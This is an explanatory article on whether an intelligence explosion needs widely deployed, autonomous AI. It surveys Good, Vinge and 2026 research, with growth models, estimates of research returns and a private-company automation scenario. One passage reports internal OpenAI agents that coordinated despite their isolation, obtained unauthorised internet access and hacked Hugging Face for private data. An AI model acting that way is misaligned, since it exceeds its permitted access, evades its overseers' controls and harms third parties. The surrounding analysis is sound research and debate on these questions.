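# Does an intelligence explosion require AI that is widely deployed and autonomous?

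## What is meant by singularity, deployment and autonomy

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that help build better AI systems, which in turn help build better ones. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Many writers use "technological singularity" for the same event, but others use it for the arrival of any superhuman intelligence, or for the upheaval in society that would come with it. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and those companies aim to automate AI research as a whole.

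An intelligence explosion is often said to require wide deployment and autonomy. Wide deployment means that AI does a large share of the work in the general economy. Autonomy means that AI works and decides with little human direction or correction. Whether an explosion needs either depends partly on facts about AI research, such as how heavily it relies on money, computing hardware and human judgement. It also depends on how the singularity is defined. Some authors define it to include a transformed society, while under other definitions one machine in one building would be enough.

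### Good's argument and its missing steps

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

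Good's argument leaves several steps unstated. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the design step has to repeat, with the first AI creating a second and the second a third. Each step also has to be large enough. If every generation finds the next improvement much harder than the last, the process dies away however clever the machines are. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" on this ground. In their models, the explosion may not follow because new ideas get harder to find, or because a scarce input, such as data or hardware, limits the loop.

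The argument also slips from "could" to "would", since a machine that could design its successor may not be allowed to. The philosopher David Chalmers addressed this in his 2010 reconstruction of the argument, which has three steps. There will be AI of human level; if so, there will soon be AI above human level; if so, there will soon be AI far above it. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers meant anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination, or people who actively prevent it. "Soon" meant within decades, so his explosion could be slower than the ones later authors describe.

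Such a chain depends mostly on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. As quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), the thesis is that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky illustrated why this matters with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The physicists cared about the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out. In the Chicago pile it was 1.0006, and the neutron output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky noted that minds are not uranium and that he was not arguing by analogy. Still, the example shows why a thesis about returns matters much more than the fact that machines can design machines.

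Good's argument involves neither customers nor an economy full of AI. His remarks on cost also give a reason to doubt that there would be a long period in which ordinary AI spreads through the world. He thought it uneconomical to build a machine with only ordinary intellectual ability, but fairly probable that double the money would buy ultraintelligence. He compared the value of an ultraintelligent machine with an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes alone had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. On that reasoning, a builder would go straight past the human level. So far, companies have instead sold many AI systems that fall well short of his definition of ultraintelligence, but that definition does not depend on his economic reasoning.

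*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), an earlier version of the argument, is more explicit about who would use the machine. It imagines a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then, for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, meaning one far faster than any science had undergone before. Good wanted there to be, sooner or later, only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations, which is far from wide deployment. The process would also begin with a human request, since people would ask the machine for the better design. Good's definition requires the machine to be able to outthink everyone, which is compatible with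 people continuing to give it instructions.

### Vinge's four routes

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) popularized the word "singularity". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once such intelligence drove progress, progress would speed up and would include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale. He called this a singularity because at that point we would have to discard our existing models of the future.

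Before Vinge used the word, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had reported a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He therefore defined the singularity by capability, even though he described enormous social consequences.

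Vinge saw four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same. The link between people and computers might grow so close that the users themselves count as superhuman. Finally, biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for the use of computers and networks to increase human abilities. He thought this was very likely an easier route than AI alone, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He guessed that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed mixed human and computer teams at chess tournaments as one way to develop the idea.

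Only some of these routes require autonomy or wide deployment. An amplified human being is superhuman without any machine acting on its own, so autonomy cannot be part of what Vinge meant by the singularity. A network that wakes up together with its users must already have a great many of them, and Vinge thought the Internet, as a combined tool of people and machines, might bring on the singularity before anything else did. Computers that wake up by themselves would not need to be widely deployed. Vinge pictured this happening on a much smaller scale, to researchers who believed they were "just tweaking some parameters". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, still listed the Internet, finely distributed systems and intelligence amplification beside plain AI research as possible paths.

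Some later definitions keep Vinge's focus on capability but drop the alternatives to AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, treat "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than all of biological humanity combined. This definition compares what machines can do with what people can do, regardless of how many businesses have bought the machines.

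### When the transformation of society is the definition

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil instead defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition requires some form of deployment, of either the machine or its inventions, because a machine transforms no one's life if nobody outside its laboratory uses it or anything it invents.

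Even so, a definition by social transformation requires only that the AI's effects spread, which can happen without the AI itself spreading. A company might keep its best system to itself and sell only the medicines that the system had designed. Human life could then change beyond recognition even if very few people ever used the system. The definition therefore implies some deployment, but it leaves open whether AI itself must do much of the world's ordinary work.

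Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used "singularity" in a similarly social sense in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that the takeoff had already started, and that people would experience the singularity gradually, with each marvel soon becoming routine. His grounds included the enormous number of people who already relied on ChatGPT, the help that AI gave to scientists, and a loop in which the economic value of AI pays for more of the infrastructure it runs on. He said this was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code with complete autonomy, and called it a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems contribute to building their more capable successors. In Altman's account, deployment is already part of the takeoff and full autonomy may come later. Someone who defines the singularity as Good defined the intelligence explosion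 can accept all of Altman's observations and still deny that the singularity has begun.

In 2013, Yudkowsky warned that the intelligence explosion is a separate thesis from the general economic or technological speedup that people had come to call a singularity. His example was economist Robin Hanson's model, in which software copies of scanned human brains do skilled work. These copies could multiply as fast as computers could, and Hanson concluded that the world economy would double in size on the order of every few months. But no mind in the model is smarter than the smartest human, and none designs a smarter one. The distinction is easy to miss, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Salamon and colleagues, cites Kurzweil and Vinge side by side as later authors who gave Good's idea a new name.

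The reverse can also happen. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress very much, because laboratory experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulations have to be followed. In that case, AI capabilities would have exploded, but everyday life would change rather little for a while.

### Two definitions from 2026

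Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. At ten times today's pace, for example, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. They focus on the case in which better software alone drives the acceleration, without new chips.

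Their wording does not mention the wider economy. In their account, deployment comes afterwards. An explosion would lead to highly capable or superhuman systems, which would then probably be used to develop new technologies and act in the world. They also observe that AI companies use the relevant systems internally first, and that much automation could happen there without outsiders seeing it. As for autonomy, "AI-driven" describes the source of the acceleration. It still allows for people to choose the goals and check the results, if they can do so without slowing things down too much.

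Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, distinguish three ideas that the older literature treats as one. AI research is automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs when AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing hardware. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

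A little mathematics makes the last distinction clear. Let A stand for the capability of AI and Ȧ for the rate at which it rises. Ord describes the usual model, in which that rate depends on some power of the capability already reached:

Ȧ = kAᵖ

Here k is a constant. If p is 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If p is greater than 1, the percentage keeps rising, and A approaches infinity at a definite date. In mathematics this is called a singularity. For example, if p = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1, then A is 2 after 0.5 years, 10 after 0.9 years and 100 after 0.99 years, and it has no finite value at the end of the year.

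Acceleration does not have to end that way, however. Ord gives the example Ȧ = A log A, where the growth rate, Ȧ divided by A, is log A, which rises as A rises. This meets Cunningham and colleagues' test for a self-sustaining acceleration, which is that growth gets faster as the level gets higher, with outside inputs held fixed. Yet A is finite on every date. Starting from 2, it passes 6 after one year, 160 after two and a million after three. A strict definition of an intelligence explosion that requires a singularity would exclude this case, despite how fast A grows.

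Ord doubts that anyone who works on such models believes the infinity will really happen. Something would stop the physical process first, so the model must stop fitting before the date at which it predicts an infinite value. The strict definition therefore describes a curve in a model. Applied to the world, it can only mean that progress follows such a curve closely over some long period.

The same events can therefore meet one definition and not the other. Suppose that AI makes three years of progress in four months and then runs out of improvements. That would be an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by Cunningham and colleagues'. Or suppose that, with all outside inputs fixed, yearly growth in capability rises from 10 per cent to 11 and then 12. This acceleration is self-sustaining, but nobody would experience years of progress in months.

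Neither definition settles whether an intelligence explosion requires wide deployment. The economists give a further reason for leaving effects on society out of the definition. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful for work in the wider economy. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate with very little effect on hospitals and building sites.

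Autonomy needs more care because some of these terms include it by definition. The definition of automatable research includes the word "autonomously", but self-sustaining acceleration requires only that the amount of human labour stays fixed, so a thousand people could direct the work throughout. "Recursive self-improvement" is used in both ways. Cunningham and colleagues report that Favaro and Clark, writing in 2026, define it as a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord applies it to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. Recursive self-improvement therefore requires autonomy under the first usage but not the second, and this difference is one of definition rather than fact.

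### Degrees of deployment and of autonomy

Deployment means putting an AI system to use. The lowest degree is internal deployment, which is use inside the company that built the system and starts well before the public hears of it. For example, an engineer at an AI company might ask an unreleased model why last night's program crashed. Commercial release gives access to outsiders, such as a student who pays a monthly fee for a chatbot that comments on her essays. Wide deployment depends on how much work AI does. A country would have reached it when AI systems handled most of its insurance claims, hospital letters and warehouse orders. Release does not guarantee wide deployment, because millions of people can own a product and use it for only ten minutes a week.

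An intelligence explosion driven by AI requires some deployment, at least internal use, because an unused model improves nothing. Chan and colleagues describe improved systems going back into the research process almost immediately, which counts as deployment even if no customer uses them. The serious disagreement is over whether an explosion also requires release and wide deployment.

A system used only internally can still have contact with the outside world. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) a set of cybersecurity evaluations to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, for private information.

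The incident also shows that autonomy is separate from deployment. Autonomy is how much work a system carries out and decides on without human direction or correction. A bookkeeper who writes a letter to a client and accepts or rejects phrases that a program offers is getting assistance. If she has the system sort and total a year's receipts and then checks the result, she has delegated a task under supervision. A fully autonomous system would run the accounts without anyone directing or checking it. It would decide what to record, pursue late payers and change its own methods.

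Autonomy in AI research increases in the same steps. At the lowest step, a system suggests the next line of code. At a middle step, it runs an experiment overnight for a researcher to examine in the morning. At the highest, it chooses what to investigate, trains its own successor and hands the work over to it. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at the leading companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all of their coding. This is well beyond assistance, but it is not yet research without human direction.

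This scale covers both how long a system works before somebody checks it and who decides what the work is for. The two can vary independently, since a system could run for a month unsupervised on a problem that a person had chosen. Ability is separate from both. Cunningham and colleagues stress that research that could be automated may not be, because slow adoption or regulation could keep human researchers in their jobs. Good's docile machine is the extreme case, with more ability than anyone alive and people still in charge. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that very capable AI must be an independent agent, and therefore also that improving AI requires one.

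### Four claims that sound alike

The claim that an intelligence explosion requires deployment can mean at least four things, and so can the claim that it requires autonomy. If a law let AI companies use their systems internally but forbade them to sell or license any of them, what would people who make the deployment claim expect to happen?

People who treat deployment as part of the definition of a singularity might say that AI could improve rapidly inside a lab, but that this would not be a singularity because life outside had not changed. No discovery about AI research could support or refute this view, because it is about what the word means.

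They might say instead that the machines would not race ahead without deployment, perhaps because the companies would run out of money for hardware or the systems would lack something they can learn only from real customers. This is an empirical claim that deployment is a necessary cause of an explosion. It needs a mechanism to support it, and one workable path to an explosion without deployment would refute it.

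A more modest view is that the ban would make the explosion later, slower or smaller. On this view, deployment speeds up an explosion that would happen anyway. Evidence that sales help AI research, even a great deal, supports this view but does not by itself support the stronger claim that the explosion requires deployment. A similar law on autonomy might require a person to approve every experiment. Waiting for each approval would slow the loop but would not necessarily stop it.

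Whether a factor is necessary for an intelligence explosion or only speeds it up depends on how the explosion is defined. Chan and colleagues include speed in their definition. Suppose, for illustration, that AI research would run ten times faster with revenue from customers and only twice as fast without it. Without revenue, two years of progress would still take a year, which is too slow to count as an explosion in their sense. Revenue would then be necessary, even though it only speeds up research. If an explosion instead means a self-sustaining acceleration, which has no minimum speed, the same revenue might not be needed.

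Finally, wide deployment might precede an intelligence explosion without helping to cause it, in which case preventing deployment would not prevent the explosion. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher level jobs as the singularity approached, eventually causing true technological unemployment, and he considered this a symptom of its approach. Chan and colleagues think the order could well be reversed, and that companies may automate AI research before most other work because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. The order matters a good deal for planning, but it does not settle whether deployment is a cause. If AI were doing half the world's office work in the year before an explosion, we would still have to find out whether the explosion had depended on any of that work.

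## An AI company that automates its own research in private

If an intelligence explosion requires deployment, a company that releases nothing cannot have one. Suppose a company trains an AI system that can do every task its researchers do, from choosing a question to training the next model. Instead of selling access to the system, the company uses it to build a better one, then uses that one to build the next. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought.

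They also assume that the company gets no new computers from the day the system takes over, so all further progress has to come from software. This includes algorithms, training methods, data, and the programs around a model that let it use tools. In reality the company would probably keep adding hardware, which they think would make an explosion more likely. If the loop still accelerates without new hardware, then neither customers nor new chips are necessary for it.

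Two widely read forecasts depend on much the same loop. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* projects superintelligence by the end of this decade, and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, projects it for 2027 (both cited in Whitfill and Wu, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). These forecasts illustrate how the loop might run, but whether it would run that way depends on how quickly research gets harder, how much compute it needs and how long each round takes.

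The company would have a very large AI workforce from the start, because training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the hardware needed to train such a model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that within a few years the number would be many millions. Chan and colleagues made a similar estimate for OpenAI, whose computers can generate around ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat that output as one researcher's daily work. OpenAI's daily capacity would therefore equal the work of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands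 that leading companies employ.

That calculation assumes that an expert-level system would need no more compute to run than today's systems, and it might need far more. Forethought considers a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until better software reduced the compute needed. The calculation also counts all the compute OpenAI uses to run its models, part of which now serves customers. A company that released nothing could use all of it for research, but it would need another way to pay for the machines.

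### When the loop accelerates

Replacing thousands of researchers with millions would speed up progress once. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to make the next one arrive sooner, even though later improvements are harder to find.

Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the following doubling takes a little over a month. If that pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite eight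 months after the start. In general, progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

The general version comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. Let A be the efficiency of the company's software, Ȧ the rate at which it rises, and L the amount of research labour. Writing ^ for a power, the equation is

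Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The number λ (lambda) allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate work or wait for one another. The number β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the team stays the same size, then once software is twice as efficient, its yearly percentage improvement falls by about a quarter.

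With human researchers, L depends on hiring. In the automated company it depends on the software itself, since a more efficient system lets the same machines run more copies. If C is the company's stock of compute, then

L = C × A

Putting this into the first equation gives

Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since C is constant, only the last term changes. As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, so growth accelerates when r is above 1.

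If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2. Making software 32 times as efficient then doubles the growth rate, because 32^0.2 is 2. A company whose software had been improving by 10 per cent a month would now see 20 per cent a month. If the two values are swapped, r is about 0.67 and the same 32-fold gain halves the growth rate, to 5 per cent a month. The workforce grows 32-fold in both examples, but in the second the increasing difficulty of the work outweighs the benefit of the larger workforce.

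Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which is the p in the equation Ȧ = kAᵖ from the previous section. Both versions of r have to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate, but otherwise their values differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and the ratio λ/β is 1.5.

A feedback loop that slows down can still produce fast progress for a while. Forethought imagines that software is doubling every month when the automated system takes over. If r is 0.7, and ignoring how researchers get in each other's way, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this with what AI now gains in a year from software and hardware together. If r is 3, the three doublings after the first take 19 days, 12 days and less than eight days.

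Ord points out that if A measures efficiency, the equations describe a "labour explosion", in which the company gets more and more researchers of the same ability. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the company could also use AI research to make its systems more intelligent. Chan and colleagues similarly note that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. Gains in ability could therefore matter more than the equations suggest, but there is no agreed way to measure them on the same scale as gains in efficiency.

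### Estimates of r from human research

No company has yet run a fully automated loop, so estimates of r are based on research done by people. If the number of researchers grows steadily, the equation implies that software eventually improves r times as fast as research effort grows. We can therefore estimate r by counting how many times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of research effort.

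Forethought draws mainly on work by the research group Epoch, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. For computer vision, Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Forethought also makes its own rough estimate for algorithms in general. Their median efficiency improved by 28 per cent a year while the computing workforce grew by about 7 per cent, which would make r about 4, but Forethought distrusts the assumptions behind this estimate.

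The estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour in three subfields of AI by counting the different authors who had published papers in each. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only one of these intervals lies wholly above 1, so the data favour a loop that accelerates but don't rule out one that slows down.

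The historical data could make r look too high or too low. Compute grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger machines. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind current language models, which brings large gains when compute is plentiful and fairly small ones when it is scarce. Researchers with a fixed stock of compute might not have found it worth much, which would make the true r lower for the private company. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, and including them would raise r. Counting authors is also a crude measure, because it misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas contributed.

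Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software would improve if Ho and Whitfill's estimates held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. Averaged over the three subfields, the estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. Software alone now doubles training efficiency every four and a half months. Starting from that rate, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now after nine doublings, or about 17 months.

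The 17-month estimate depends on an unusually high λ. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ord caps λ at 1, as do Whitfill and Wu. If β were lowered in proportion, r would stay the same and the loop would still accelerate, but more slowly, because the speed of the acceleration depends on λ minus β, which would shrink. With r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about three years if λ is 0.6. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, so they leave out the initial jump from replacing thousands of researchers with millions.

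### Scarce compute for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and in this case the number of computers is fixed. If millions of AI researchers had to share the computers that once ran experiments for a few thousand people, most of them might have to wait for a turn.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 2, companies use 2 per cent less compute per worker when the price of labour falls by 1 per cent relative to that of compute. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when it is below 1, so the scarce one limits progress.

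Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ has to exceed β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's share in research, so the condition is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers could already produce an explosion without AI.

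Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, one per company per year, and looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, which use more compute every year. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

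The two results come from the same companies and years. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per person, which looks like substitution. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. Whether the data suggest that compute and labor are substitutes or complements therefore depends on what counts as an experiment.

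Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this is especially bad for the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that matters for an explosion, though not by enough to be sure of the difference.

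Forethought gives several reasons why the company might get around the compute shortage. Better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A company with abundant AI labour could also design its experiments better, fix bugs beforehand, and stop each run as soon as the result was clear. Some kinds of research, such as finding better ways to prompt a model, need few large experiments.

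Whitfill and Wu's second version of the model contains a reply to part of this. Suppose the company needs to test its ideas at the size of its best model. An algorithm that makes experiments twice as efficient also makes the best model effectively twice as large, so the company can run only as many tests as before. If it could learn from experiments a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand times as many, but it would get that gain only once. For research to keep accelerating, the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. They might, since this is a research skill and they would be improving at research, but nobody has measured it.

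Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and a shortage of compute seems to be the most serious objection to the private case. Customers would help only to the extent that they paid for more hardware. Forethought first guessed that r was between 1 and 4, after allowing for improvements that the historical estimates leave out. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the company's hardware is fixed.

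### How much progress in a year

Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated the private company in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They take the middle case, in which σ is 1, and give labour and compute equal weight, so only half of λ counts towards r. Their median value for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They reach the median by starting from Epoch's figure for computer vision and adjusting it five times:

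| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| People improve models further after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software advances up to 2030 | 1.2 |

Every step is a judgement, and the result is only slightly above 1. Without the doubling in the first adjustment, it would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and give a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate at all after the initial jump.

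Davidson and Houlden estimate that jump separately. They suppose that the company can replace each researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. Progress speeds up by far less than that, because researchers get in each other's way and experiments are scarce. In the simulation's equations, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers surveyed about the same situation guessed on average that all AI progress would be about five times as fast, with answers ranging from two to twenty. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32 times for software progress, with a median of 8.

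The simulation gives the company about a 60 per cent chance of making at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of making at least ten. A year of AI progress means a year at the recent pace, with software and hardware both improving. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone require six years of software progress.

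At the median values, most of this comes from the initial jump. An eightfold speed-up in software progress would by itself produce four years of AI progress in a year, even if progress never accelerated again. The feedback loop adds little. With λ at 0.6, half of it counting, and β at 0.25, the growth rate varies with A^0.05, so software would have to become about a million times as efficient before the growth rate doubled. A company could therefore have an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense while its progress hardly accelerated after the first day. The result would depend much more on how good the first automated researchers were than on whether r was slightly above or below 1.

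The loop would also run into limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero when no further improvement is possible. To guess how far away that is, they compare a human brain, which performs perhaps 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, with a first automated researcher that takes 10^28 operations to train. On those numbers, the machine could become 10,000 times as efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person does. They see considerable room beyond that, since people do not live long and spend little of their time studying AI. They put the limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first system's efficiency, and call this their most uncertain estimate. By a rough calculation, their model gives about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

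### Training runs and generation time

The largest training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each new generation of the system needed a run that long, the company could produce at most four a year, however many brilliant researchers it had.

Forethought offers two replies. The company can make some improvements by adjusting its existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, and it can use better algorithms to shorten training runs. If a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company could use a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful system. Efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also increase capability, so Forethought tested a variant of the simulation in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. If five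 doublings of software would otherwise have doubled the pace, this variant requires six. The change made almost no difference to the probabilities.

But that variant allows training times to keep halving for as long as progress keeps accelerating. In August 2026, Ord showed why this matters. The equations above treat progress as continuous, as if each improvement to the company's software immediately helped to produce the next. Real feedback loops proceed in steps, and Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. He proves that growth towards a vertical asymptote (infinite capability at a definite date) requires the improvements to add up without limit and the generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period.

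Suppose the first round takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years, so an asymptote is possible. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end of the year, however large the improvements are. An asymptote also requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, and there is no date by which infinitely many rounds have taken place.

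Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds of improvement, such as rewriting the program around a model, are already short, but he expects that repeating only those would soon stop producing gains. He therefore expects that progress in an explosion would first accelerate, as AI took over more of the research and the generation time fell towards a minimum set by the machines' speed. After reaching that minimum, growth would continue at a high but steady percentage rate, then level off as the systems approached some limit.

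This is a strong objection to an explosion in the strictest sense, but a much weaker one to years of progress in months. Ord says that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year and bring many of the same dangers, although the curve would keep its shape. His analysis also implies that an r above 1 in the historical data is only limited evidence for acceleration. The estimates of r measure returns over the range that researchers have already covered, whereas the existence of an asymptote depends on what happens over the whole range still to come.

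### What the case assumes about deployment and autonomy

These equations have no term for customers. Research labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, and the company already has both. It has to use the system internally, but it does not have to release it, and nobody outside the company has to change how they work. If r is above 1 under these conditions, or if the initial jump is large enough, an intelligence explosion is possible without release or wide deployment.

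Anyone still defending that claim would have to reject one of the starting conditions. The company begins with a system that can already do all of its researchers' work, and it might be impossible to build such a system without data from real use. The company also begins with an enormous stock of compute, which someone must have paid for. And if r is below 1 with hardware fixed, and the initial jump is small, the company would need more machines to keep going.

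This case depends much more on autonomy. Forethought defines the system as one that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Its simulation also assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand what the systems have found, make sure they are safe, or consider the legal risks. People can still contribute. Whitfill and Wu's equation adds human and AI labour together, and human labour matters less and less because it stays constant while AI labour grows. A person could also choose the goal at the outset, as long as no step in the research has to wait for a person.

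Such waiting would set a minimum for Ord's generation time. If a committee took a month to approve each new model, each generation would take at least a month. That would rule out a vertical asymptote, which was unlikely anyway, but would still allow up to twelve generations a year. Forethought suggests that people might even hold the growth rate roughly constant by slowing the work when it seemed too fast and letting it speed up when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the Covid pandemic.

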